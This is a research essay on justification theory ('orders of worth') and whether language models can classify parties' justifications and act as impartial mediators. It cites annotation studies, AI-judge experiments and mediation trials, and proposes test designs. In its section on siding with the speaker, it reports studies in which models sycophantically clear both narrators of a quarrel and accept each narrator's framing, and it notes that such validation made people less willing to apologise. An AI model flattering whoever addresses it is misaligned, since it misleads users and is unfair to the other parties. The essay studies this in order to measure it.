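Sharon also calls the vitalist order emergent, yet says that it and the domestic order have always largely dominated medicine. Both could be true if the order is old in hospitals but new in technology companies' speeches. Boltanski and Thévenot may then have missed it because they were reading guides to office life. The lecture *Health disrupted* (Sharon, 2020) raises a different doubt by describing health as a "super-value" in today's public morality. If almost nobody will argue against health, it may be a shared assumption of most disputes rather than one side's principle.

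Frequent mention of a topic is therefore weak evidence for a new order. Better evidence would come from people who hold to a principle after conceding every other point. For example, someone might want all employees to wear heart monitors. If she drops the idea when she learns that it costs too much or treats part-time staff unfairly, health was not her only standard, and perhaps not her main one. If she accepts that the scheme is expensive, inefficient and unequal but still defends it because fewer people will die, the existing orders don't explain her position.

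A new order would also need its own test. The green order has become stronger in this respect. Centemeri notes that European directives on habitats and environmental assessment turned the value of nature into official categories and procedures, so the opponents at Malpensa could demand an assessment by name. Medicine has tests too, such as clinical trials. Both trials and environmental assessments use methods that an industrial engineer would recognise, so the method alone can't show whether a test belongs to a new order. That depends on whether people accept longer life, or a living heath, as the result that settles the dispute.

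Because some illnesses are permanent, a vitalist order that gave healthy people more worth than sick people would violate the requirement of common humanity. It would instead have to honour people who protect health, including patients. Researchers would need to check whether people who argue from health actually judge one another that way.

Adding enough orders would make the classification impossible to disprove, because every claim would fit somewhere. People sorting claims would probably also disagree more often. A reasonable standard for adding an order would be that several people, working separately, find claims from different disputes that fit none of the existing orders but share a measure of worth and a kind of evidence. The project order came closer to this standard than the vitalist one has so far, because Boltanski and Chiapello could compare two periods and show what the original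 six orders failed to explain.

An arbiter can work without knowing how many kinds of justification there are. If a party says that a scheme will save lives, the arbiter can ask what evidence would change the party's mind, and the answer will usually be more useful than deciding whether the claim is "vitalist" or "civic". If a claim fits no category, the arbiter can leave it in the party's own words until there are enough such claims to compare.

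## Can an AI system recognise which kind of justification a party is using?

An arbiter needs a rough idea of what a party's claim rests on before it can ask what evidence would change the party's mind. Human listeners often guess this from a sentence or two. Testing whether a computer program does it well first requires defining the task, and the sociologists' own coding rules are a good place to start.

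### What the system has to record

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio break every claim into five elements. In one of their examples, Helsinki tenants said a plan to reduce their role in negotiations would lead the city to raise rents.

| Element | Question | The Helsinki tenants' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Who makes the claim? | A local civil society organisation |
| Addressee | To whom? | The local political establishment |
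| Means | How? | A statement |
| Content | What do they want? | A right to take part in decisions on rents |
| Justification | Why? | Civic +, market − |

For each of the eight orders, a claim can appeal to it (coded as a plus), criticise it (a minus) or not invoke it at all, so a single claim has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codings. Most of these will never occur, but coding a claim is still much harder than deciding whether somebody is for or against a plan.

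The signs are ambiguous even in this short example. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio code the complaint about rents as a criticism of the market order, presumably because the city would be putting money first. But the tenants might think that rents should be affordable, which would make price their own standard. Baden and Springer's scheme in *Com(ple)menting the news on the financial crisis* (2014) fits this second reading, since it lists "affordable" and "costly" as examples of one economic standard, which a plan can pass or fail. A program has to distinguish criticism of a plan on grounds of price from criticism of using price as a standard, because a cap on rents might resolve the first complaint but would not resolve the second.

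Automatic labels of whether a text is for or against something are fairly stable when the text takes a clear side. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a study of dialogue systems, automatically labelled texts about hunting as for, against or neutral towards five concepts. Two runs over the same texts agreed at 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a separate check, two labellings differed on 12% of the cases that the original labels marked as for or against, but on 62% of the neutral ones. Agreement was lowest for the most abstract concept, "good". Orders of worth are abstract too, and people often mention one without saying whether they approve of it.

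### How often do people agree?

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio do not report how often two coders chose the same orders, so it is unclear how much their percentages depend on who did the coding. Baden and Springer studied German news and readers' comments about the European debt crisis. One trained assistant coded the comments and, when coding again, made the same decisions 78% of the time, averaged over all the variables in a complicated scheme. This shows that one person can apply the scheme fairly consistently, but a second person might apply it differently.

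The best evidence on agreement between people comes from Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions*. They labelled tweets about atheism, Donald Trump and feminism using Baden and Springer's seven kinds of reason, which are adapted from Boltanski and Thévenot. Two of the researchers independently labelled 34 tweets. Their agreement on how strongly a tweet supported or opposed its topic was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa. Their agreement on the kind of reason was below 0.07 for five of the seven categories, 0.58 for the moral one and 1.0 for the ecological one, though with so few tweets, a perfect score on a rare category may rest on one or two cases. Agreement among the 66 crowd workers who labelled all 169 tweets was 0.69 for support or opposition and 0.23 or lower for the reasons.

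Some of this disagreement arises because individual workers label inconsistently. When eight workers labelled some tweets twice, with other work in between, they chose exactly the same set of reasons in 38% of cases and completely different reasons in 24%.

Tweets are hard to classify because they are short and nobody asks the writer to explain. The categories add to the difficulty because they separate what is fair ("moral") from what is legal and accepted ("civic"), although Boltanski and Thévenot's civic order includes both, and because they leave out the domestic order. Coders working from a whole hearing would probably agree more often. Still, the two researchers knew the categories well, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their low agreement.

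The two experts later discussed every tweet with a third until they agreed. Such discussions produce usable labels but can make them look more reliable than they are. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which codes how language models behave when a user pushes them, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after adjudication. The study attributes most of the higher figure to the consistency of one person's rulings.

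People agree much more on the other parts of the grid. In MEDCON, a content analysis of news, agreement between coders was between 0.79 and 0.85 on who was speaking and on whether a news item contained opposing positions. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), five people labelled 50 explanations that citizens wrote for their survey choices. The labellers agreed well on the topic but much less on the values, emotions and arguments. A system could therefore fill in most of the grid reliably and still misidentify the justification, which is the part an arbiter needs most.

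### Why vocabulary misleads

The first program for recognising orders of worth, described in *Learning to Classify Morals and Conventions* (Solans, Tauchmann and colleagues, 2020), predates today's language models. It used eight small neural networks, one for each order. Each network gave a sentence a score between 0 and 1 for its own order, so a sentence could belong to several orders or none. The sentences came from descriptions of software on GitHub, discussions on Reddit and abstracts of research papers. Experts labelled some sentences, trained the networks on them, checked the networks' labels for new sentences and then retrained the networks.

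| Order of worth | Accuracy | Training examples | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic | 90.2% | 477 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Green | 90.1% | 280 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Market | 87.0% | 1,082 | 1 in 100 |
| Domestic | 86.6% | 475 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fame | 81.2% | 301 | 1 in 100 |
| Project | 80.1% | 521 | 1 in 100 |
| Inspired | 80.1% | 355 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Industrial | 75.0% | 1,289 | 1 in 10 |

The networks' mean accuracy was 83.7%. Guessing would have given 50%, because the researchers tested each network on equal numbers of sentences that did and did not belong to its order. The industrial network had the most examples but the lowest accuracy, probably because nearly every sentence in technical writing sounds industrial, so vocabulary does little to distinguish a justification from a description.

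Solans and colleagues assign a sentence to an order only if it refers to a practical test of worth. For the industrial order, this means a standardised process that produces something efficiently. A word like "effective" is not enough, so they reject the industrial label for a sentence from a research abstract that says "effective" soil mapping can raise farm yields, reduce inputs and help protect the environment. They accept it for a Reddit comment about modelling particle interactions in a more computationally efficient way. Another commenter would prefer a program to generate Java code that they could adjust by hand, and Solans and colleagues assign that comment to the domestic order.

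The rule is sound, but some of these labels are debatable. Higher yields from fewer inputs are a good example of industrial proof, so other coders could reasonably label the sentence about soil both industrial and green. The person who wants Java code may just be stating a preference, without claiming that it serves anyone else. The researchers discussed their labels with outside experts but don't report how often they agreed, so some of the networks' error may reflect disagreement about the theory.

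The day-care dispute shows how to apply the rule. Suppose one parent says, "Our director is effective. Ask any family that has known her for twenty years." Another says, "Our director is effective. The children's language scores rose every year." The first parent offers testimony from people who trust the director, which is domestic evidence, and the second offers measurements, which are industrial evidence. A program that classified the claims by the word "effective" would give both the same label.

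Solans and colleagues also used keywords to select the documents for their training data. Their most important civic keywords include "children", which could appear in every argument about a day-care centre. "License" is on both the civic and the market lists. Networks trained on these documents may do worse with people who argue from equality without using the expected words. The researchers think the orders show up better in discussions where people have to defend their positions, and suggest studying conversations next.

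### The base-rate problem

The share of labels that are right in use depends on how common the order is, so an accuracy of 90% does not mean that 90% of them will be right. The following calculation shows this, assuming that a program detects 90% of the civic sentences (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90% of the others (its specificity). These figures are illustrative but close to the accuracy of the civic network.

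If 1 sentence in 1,000 is civic, as Solans and colleagues estimated for their material, 100,000 sentences contain 100 civic ones. The program finds 90 of them. It also wrongly labels 10% of the other 99,900 as civic, which is 9,990 sentences. Only 90 of its 10,080 civic labels, about 1%, are right.

In the Finnish debate about globalisation, 82% of claims were civic. Of 1,000 such claims, the program would correctly label 738 as civic and wrongly label 18, so about 98% of its civic labels would be right. In general, if p is the frequency of an order, the share of correct labels is

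sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The next table applies the same assumptions to other frequencies. It also shows how often the program would be right when it classifies an order as absent.

| Frequency of the order | Example | "Present" is right | "Absent" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Civic, in technical text | 1% | Over 99% |
| 2% | Domestic, in the globalisation debate | 16% | Over 99% |
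| 18% | Industrial, in the globalisation debate | 66% | 98% |
| 82% | Civic, in the globalisation debate | 98% | 66% |

So even in a real public debate, most of the program's domestic labels would be wrong. Where most arguments are civic, a third of the claims it marks as not civic would be civic. An arbiter can reduce these errors by taking into account how often each kind of argument appeared in earlier disputes of the same kind, but then it needs more evidence before it accepts that somebody is making an unusual argument. It is therefore most likely to misread a party who makes the only domestic claim in a hearing.

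Raw accuracy can be a misleading target because the frequencies are uneven. A program that labelled every claim in the Finnish debate as civic, without reading any, would be right 82% of the time.

### What language models can do

Nobody appears to have published a test of current language models on orders of worth in disputes between people. The closest large body of work uses moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Fairness overlaps with the civic order, and loyalty and authority overlap with the domestic one. The market and industrial orders have no equivalent in the theory, so the results don't measure how well a model would recognise these two kinds of argument, which are among the most common in the Finnish studies.

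Researchers long used word lists to label kinds of justification. In *Quantitative and qualitative analysis of moral foundations in argumentation*, Landowska, Budzyńska and Zhang (2024) used one to label about 9,000 arguments from real discussions, with an estimated accuracy of 83%. They found that supporting arguments often relied on loyalty and authority, while attacking arguments used care.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested three language models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models labelled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and extracts from news articles for the presence of each of the five foundations. Nearly 700 people had already labelled these texts and often disagreed, so the study used a statistical model to estimate both the most probable label for each text and how reliable each annotator was.

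By this measure, the language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19.4% of the cases where a foundation was present, while people missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. Fairness, the foundation closest to the civic order, was the hardest for them. On the Reddit comments, Claude Sonnet 4 marked fairness as present in 27% of the texts that lacked it, and DeepSeek-V3 missed it in 36% of the texts that had it.

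These error rates can replace the illustrative 90% in the calculation above. If an order occurs in 2% of claims, about 9% of a model's positive labels would be right, and the figure for the average human annotator is also about 9%. At 18%, roughly half would be right for either. The models find many more of the true cases, but a single positive label from a model deserves no more trust than one from a person. (This assumes that the error rates for moral foundations carry over to orders of worth, which nobody has checked.)

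Some of the extra cases the models found would be of little use to an arbiter, even though an outside expert sided with the models in most of the disputed posts that the researchers checked. In one Reddit comment, somebody tells the owner of a missing cat to report the theft to the police. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the comment as an appeal to authority, although no human annotator had found any moral language in it. But advising somebody to call the police is different from arguing that people should respect authority. For another comment, about a therapist who broke a confidence, the model marked all five foundations. An arbiter that found every order in a claim could not tell which evidence to ask for.

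The instructions also combined each virtue with its opposite, as in "fairness/cheating", and required the models only to detect whether the foundation was present. The models therefore did not have to distinguish texts that affirmed a standard from texts that attacked it, which is half of the task in analysing justifications.

Studies of other coding tasks disagree about how far to trust language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, all using the same instructions. The recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and both groups tended to have difficulty with the same ambiguous texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models.

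*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports worse results. The models it tested on identifying features of rituals, such as people singing or moving in time with each other, agreed with one another less than human coders did. Even on synchronous singing, where human agreement was almost perfect, the models' mean F1 score was only 0.57. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Some of the models were weak, and one marked nearly every feature as present in nearly every text. That probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, though descriptions of rituals may also be harder to interpret than political texts. Both studies found that models do better where people agree.

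Training also matters for human annotators. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators given the same instructions as the models marked which texts used moral language to support a demand. The two students, who had a few months' experience, found it in 23–24% of texts, while the three experts found it in 38% on average. Asking the models to explain their answers made them agree with each other more but did not make them more accurate. Several models may therefore give the same label with similar explanations and all be wrong.

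The models in the 2025 studies are now old, and current ones would probably do better. A current model could likely name the main order in a clear claim about as reliably as a trained coder. There is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for claims that mix orders or criticise one, and better models won't remove the ambiguity that makes people disagree.

### What a proper test would need

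A proper test would use transcripts of real disputes, including the replies and the documents the parties relied on. They should come from several countries and subjects, since the order people usually invoke varies with both. Some orders are so rare that researchers would have to seek out extra examples and then correct the results for their true frequency. The transcripts should also include interests, personal attachments and claims that fit no order, to show whether a model forces them into one.

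Coders should first agree on where each claim begins and ends, because otherwise they may be labelling different things. MEDCON's *Coding Procedure* follows this order. Its coders marked the actors, positions and justifications in a news item and compared their markings with a partner. Two people coded each item, and the pairs changed frequently so that no pair developed its own habits. A test of orders of worth should also report agreement for each order separately, measured before the coders discuss their labels.

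Where good coders still disagree about a claim, the test should keep both labels. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) set a precedent by letting its three annotators mark an act as ambiguous when several moral foundations were equally plausible. A model that gives one confident answer to a claim the coders disagree on should lose marks, even if its answer matches the majority.

Researchers could check whether a model relies on vocabulary by rewriting claims in pairs. In one version they would keep the evidence and change the telling words, and in the other keep the words and change the evidence. The label should change only when the evidence does. They could also attribute the same claim to a company, a parish and a trade union, to see whether the model is labelling the speaker. (A model may also lean towards an order that it prefers itself, which is the subject of the next section.)

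The test should cover pairs of opposing claims as well as single ones, because an arbiter has to know whether the two sides accept the same kind of proof. Labelling each claim by its kind of justification may not show this. In Lyon, the residents of Gerland and their councillor both made civic arguments but disagreed about what democracy required. A more useful answer from the model would state what each side would accept as proof and whether the other side accepts it too.

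Unlike coders of old newspapers, a model in a live dispute can ask the party to clarify. The test should therefore allow three responses: give a label, decline to give one, or ask a question. Parties lose patience with questions, but a wrong label may do more harm. If it does ten times as much harm as a question, the model should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, provided that the answer would settle the matter. This works only if the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, so the test has to measure that too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests that disagreement between several models is another sign that a claim is ambiguous, though their agreement is weaker evidence that it is clear.

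The researchers would also need to score the questions. Most parents wouldn't understand "Are you making a civic argument?", but they could much more easily answer "If the city showed that closing the centre saves money, would you accept the closure?" The parties could then read a plain restatement of their claim and correct it. Their corrections would be better evidence than a third coder's opinion. However, a strategic party, like the opponents of the Californian dam who argued about electricity prices, may confirm a reason far from what it cares about most.

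## Do language models fall back on one kind of justification?

A model can classify every claim correctly and still give an answer that ignores those classifications. For example, it might label the day-care parents' complaint as civic and the city's defence as market, then explain at length what studies show about the best size for a day-care centre, which neither side had asked about.

### Three faults that can look alike

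At least three faults could produce such an answer. The model may apply a default order whatever the parties say. It may side with whoever is using it by adopting that person's order. Or it may turn claims into preferences, which a party would trade for enough of something else. The table shows how each fault would look in the day-care dispute.

| Fault | What the parents hear when they ask | What the city hears when it asks |
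|---|---|---|
| Default order (here industrial) | Children's results should decide | Children's results should decide |
| Siding with the speaker | Equal treatment should decide | The budget should decide |
| Turning claims into preferences | How much do you want the centre, and what would you take instead? | How much do you want the saving, and what would you give for it? |

A single answer may not show which fault a model has. If the model tells the parents that equal treatment should decide the dispute, it may be siding with them or applying a civic default. To find out, someone has to ask again on behalf of the city. The two faults also need opposite remedies, because a model with a default order pays too little attention to the parties' terms, while a model that sides with the speaker adopts that speaker's terms too readily.

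Researchers have studied related behaviour in courts, family quarrels and bargaining games, but they recorded verdicts and choices rather than orders of worth. The claims below about orders of worth are therefore inferences.

### AI judges keep to the rules

The clearest sign that language models fall back on one kind of justification comes from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, much like law students who had done the same experiment.

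Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary, which the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts can't establish that, because a habit learned in training could also persist despite such prompts.

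A 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used the question of which state's law applied to a car accident that injured a passenger. The experiment again varied how sympathetic the parties were, and also varied whether the law set a firm rule or a flexible standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. "Correct" here means following the law on its face. Under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from that reading may be using discretion the law allows, so some of the 48% of judges' answers counted as incorrect may not be mistakes.

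The experiments can't show whether this is a civic default. Rules and official documents carry weight in the civic order, but people can also follow precedent out of respect for tradition (domestic) or because it makes outcomes predictable (industrial). Sympathy for a defendant isn't an order of worth either, and nobody in these cases made, say, a domestic argument that the model then answered in civic terms.

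The experiments do suggest that a model will stick to a test once somebody has given it one. This would help with internal criticism. In Boltanski and Thévenot's example of an examiner swayed by a pupil's elegant jacket, GPT-5 might well have ignored the jacket. Their other example is harder. An examination is held while police beat students outside, and a teacher objects and wants to set the test aside. A judge that treats everything outside the test as irrelevant would never consider the objection.

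There is less evidence outside the courtroom. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of values from real conversations with a language model. Such a hierarchy can show which values come up often, but frequency alone doesn't show that the model defaults to them. If many users want help with code, efficiency will rightly come up a lot. To identify a default, researchers have to compare the values in the model's answers with those in the users' questions.

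### Siding with whoever tells the story

The evidence that models side with the speaker is more extensive, and it comes from ordinary quarrels. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the narrator and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then gave each version separately to 11 language models, which could answer only that the narrator was at fault or not at fault. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs.

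In one version of a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. If a model judges each of them not at fault, its answers imply both that the child's anger was justified and that there was nothing to be angry about.

Cheng and colleagues also let the models answer freely and checked whether they accepted the narrator's framing without questioning it. Accepting the framing comes closer to adopting a speaker's order than the verdict does.

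| Model | Cleared both narrators | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Average of all 11 | 48% | 76% |

GPT-5 was fairly consistent about who was at fault, but it accepted both framings in four pairs out of five. A test of verdicts alone would have missed this. An arbiter that behaved this way could keep its decision steady while changing its reasons to suit each reader.

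The framing figures are probably too high, though. GPT-4o did the scoring, and Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed well with human annotators. But Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people score 100 answers to similar posts using the same instructions. One person found an accepted framing in 31% of the answers and the other in 36%, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

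Klem and Peters tested newer models on 1,000 of the paired conflicts in April and May 2026. They sent each pair to the models through both the developer API and the consumer apps. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
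| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

So the fault was still present in spring 2026, and three of the four models showed it more in the form that most people use. Stronger models have come out since, and these figures may not apply to them.

Some of this may be leniency rather than flattery. A model that answered "not at fault" to 70% of all stories, at random, would clear both narrators in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), about the average that Cheng and colleagues found. The models could also give only two answers, neither of which meant that nobody had done anything very wrong.

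Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Counting only the faithful versions lowered the rate of clearing both sides by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial, so bad rewriting explains only part of the result.

Another result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that the user's presence matters less than the story's point of view. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party, GPT-4o accepted both framings in 25% of pairs, down from 74%. But it still cleared both main characters in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before, siding each time with the person whose version it had read.

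*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different set of 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. Four models judged several versions of each dilemma. Changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, barely more than changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the conflict unchanged, altered 24.3%. But the models often judged narrators more harshly when they added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong, so the models evidently don't agree with everything a speaker asserts.

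This tentatively suggests that an arbiter can be influenced by which facts each party chooses to tell, because those facts often imply an order. The child's version is about what a parent owes a child, a domestic matter. The mother calls her night out "much-needed", which sounds more like a personal interest. A model given the accounts one at a time may pick up a different standard from each, even if nobody states one. Rewording one party's account neutrally wouldn't fix this, because the same facts would still be missing.

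The risk is therefore greatest when a mediator meets the parties separately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study with 2,405 participants, gives a reason to take it seriously. As Cheng and colleagues summarise its results, people whose actions a model had validated became less willing to take responsibility and apologise. Two parties could each leave a private session more certain of being right. In a joint hearing, the model would have both accounts in front of it, and none of these paired tests shows what it would do then. (Tests of AI mediators with live disputants come up in the next section.)

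Both sets of experiments tested GPT-4o. When it acted as a judge, a sympathetic defendant didn't change its rulings, but when it acted as an adviser, it cleared both sides of a quarrel 40% of the time. These results are compatible, because the defendant wasn't the one asking the model and the court had a body of law to apply. Still, they make it hard to call the model rigid or compliant in general, since its behaviour in one kind of dispute is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

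Making a model more consistent can also make it favour one kind of justification. Cheng and colleagues trained models to favour a single value, such as honesty, trust or responsibility, and these models cleared both sides less often. The model trained to favour responsibility did best, clearing both sides in 23% of pairs. It was more consistent because it had something like a default. In a dispute where one party argues from responsibility and the other from creativity, that model might consistently be unfair to the second party.

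### Claims turned into preferences

There is much less evidence that language models tend to turn claims into preferences, and most of it is indirect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. Each pair had one model trained only to predict text and one that had also gone through alignment, the later training that makes a model give answers people approve of.

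The unaligned model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The aligned models usually did better in single-round games and choices between lotteries, where people behave more as textbook theory says they should. In the single-round games, the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Longer games depend more on reciprocity and retaliation.

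A mediator that predicted textbook behaviour might propose a deal that leaves both sides better off on paper, without foreseeing that one will refuse it out of anger. It also wouldn't predict the reaction of the settlers and refugees who responded worse to a peace deal when money was added. But this is a guess about how the finding might apply to mediation. Everyone in these games already had a payoff, so the games contained no claims of right for a model to misread, and a model that predicts people poorly may still restate their claims accurately.

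The person who sets up the mediator may also introduce the fault. If the instructions are to find the option that gives both sides the highest satisfaction, the model has to treat equality and savings as amounts of satisfaction. A form that asks parents to rate "equal treatment" from 1 to 10 has the same effect. The model is following its instructions, so a model that follows instructions better would still have the fault.

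### Where the habits could come from

Training data is a likely cause of such a habit. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner in April 2026, describes AI as trained on the "official story" of law. Published opinions present a decision as the result of rules and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model trained on them would naturally write, and perhaps decide, as if only the rules counted. If this is right, a model trained on company reports might favor market or industrial justifications, but nobody has shown this for disputes.

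To explain why models side with the speaker, Cheng and colleagues looked at data that companies use to train models, which record which of two answers people prefer. In advice questions, the preferred answers validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. Training can amplify this small difference. But they found no significant difference in how often preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing. People's preference for validation may explain why models reassure users so much, but it explains much less well why models argue in users' terms.

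Instructions also matter. Klem and Peters compared apps and developer interfaces that offer the same named models, so the large differences between them must come from how companies deploy the models. Hidden instructions to be warm and supportive are a plausible cause, though the study could not identify one. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but this seems unlikely because the same company offers both the app and the interface, and the interface produced the highest rate of all.

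The wording of the task may matter most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 of their stories and varied only how they asked for a judgement, for instance by requesting the explanation before the verdict. Agreement between the structured versions was 67.6%, and only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three arrangements compared. In one arrangement, the model gave free-form advice, which another model then converted into a verdict. People who did this conversion agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent instability comes from the conversion. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports a similar problem in law, where changing the format of a question could lead models to very different readings of a legal text. GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case may therefore depend on the question having a settled answer.

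If wording can change whom a model blames, it can probably also change which order of worth the model appeals to. "What would be fair to everyone?" invites a civic answer, while "What would work best?" invites an industrial one. An operator could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a tendency of the model.

The disputes may also explain a one-sided pattern. Most claims in the Finnish debate on globalisation were civic, so a model that gave mostly civic answers there might just be reflecting the debate.

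### A test with paired disputes

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could rewrite one dispute many times, changing only which order each party argues from. The day-care dispute already has an argument from each of the eight orders for keeping the centre open, so they would only need to write eight more for closing it. If the parents and the city always argue from different orders, this makes 8 × 7 = 56 versions. Every version would have the same demands and the same file of facts, with evidence for every order, such as accounts, a comparison of districts, language scores and letters from families.

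Each order then appears in 14 versions and is absent from the other 42. Coders who have not seen the parties' arguments record which orders the model's answer relies on. Two rates matter for each order:

retention = answers that rely on the order when a party invoked it ÷ 14

intrusion = answers that rely on the order when neither party invoked it ÷ 42

The following results are invented, to show how to read them.

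| Order | Retention | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 13 of 14 (93%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Civic | 11 of 14 (79%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Domestic | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

This model would default to industrial justification. Its answers bring up efficiency or expertise in half of the disputes where nobody mentioned them, and they usually drop domestic claims. The civic intrusions may be coding errors. If coders wrongly see an order in 16% of answers, as language models did with moral foundations, about 7 of the 42 answers would be falsely counted as intrusions.

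To measure whether a model sides with the speaker, researchers would present all 56 versions twice, once with the parents asking and once with the city asking. The model would get both arguments in full each time, and the researchers would vary which came first. The measure is how much more often the answers rely on the asker's kind of justification than on the other party's. If those rates were 80% and 45%, the gap would be 35 points. For an impartial mediator, it should be close to zero.

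To measure how often a model treats claims as preferences, coders would look at the versions of each dispute in which nobody argued from price or offered a trade. They would count the answers that respond to a claim only by asking how strongly the party feels or what it would accept in exchange. An answer that addresses the party's reason and also suggests a concession should not count, because suggesting concessions is a normal part of mediation.

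In each version, the model should restate both claims and then recommend a solution, and the coders should score the restatement and the recommendation separately. A restatement should keep each party's kind of justification nearly every time. A recommendation may reasonably introduce another kind, as the Canadian oil company did when it used the language of stewardship to combine profit and environmental goals. A default would show up as the same kind of justification recurring whatever the parties argue.

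A model could fall back on one kind of justification because of the dispute chosen for the test, since closing a public service invites talk of budgets. Researchers should repeat the test with several other disputes, such as a contested inheritance or a quarrel in an orchestra, and give some versions to human mediators for comparison. They should run each version more than once, with different instructions, and in the app that parties would use. People should also check the rewritten arguments, given how many details went missing from the Reddit stories.

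All this measures only what the model writes. In the lecture, Posner warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drives its decision. Researchers can check this by changing the evidence. Suppose a model recommends keeping the centre open and gives equal treatment as its only reason. The researchers then change the accounts so that closure saves twice as much, but leave the comparison between districts unchanged. If the recommendation changes and the model still gives equal treatment as its reason, then cost was driving the decision even though the model didn't mention it.

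## How well do AI mediators and arbitrators perform so far?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an AI mediator preserves the parties' kinds of justification while they argue. Researchers have instead measured outcomes such as whether people calmed down, how many points they earned and whether they accepted a proposal. A mediator could do well on all of these without restating anybody's reasons correctly. Two useful questions about each result are therefore what the researchers counted as success and whether they checked that the mediator preserved the parties' reasons.

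### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026) came close to a live test in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in an invented dispute. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

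GPT-4o played the buyer every time, and the sellers learned only afterwards that the buyer was an AI. In earlier rounds of this role-play, disputes had usually broken down when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger. But many human buyers never got angry, so there was little for a mediator to do.

Each seller had an AI mediator, a human one or none. The human mediators were untrained online workers. In the AI condition, after each message, a small version of GPT-5 rated how much the dispute needed an intervention from 1 to 10, and if the rating was above 7, the full GPT-5 wrote one. Human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the parties settle the matter themselves if possible and to step in if they became hostile, got stuck or misunderstood each other. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each party cared about each issue. After eight messages, either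 party could propose a deal or walk away.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Negative emotion after the mediator's messages | Share of chances used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | 38% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% | No significant change | 7% |
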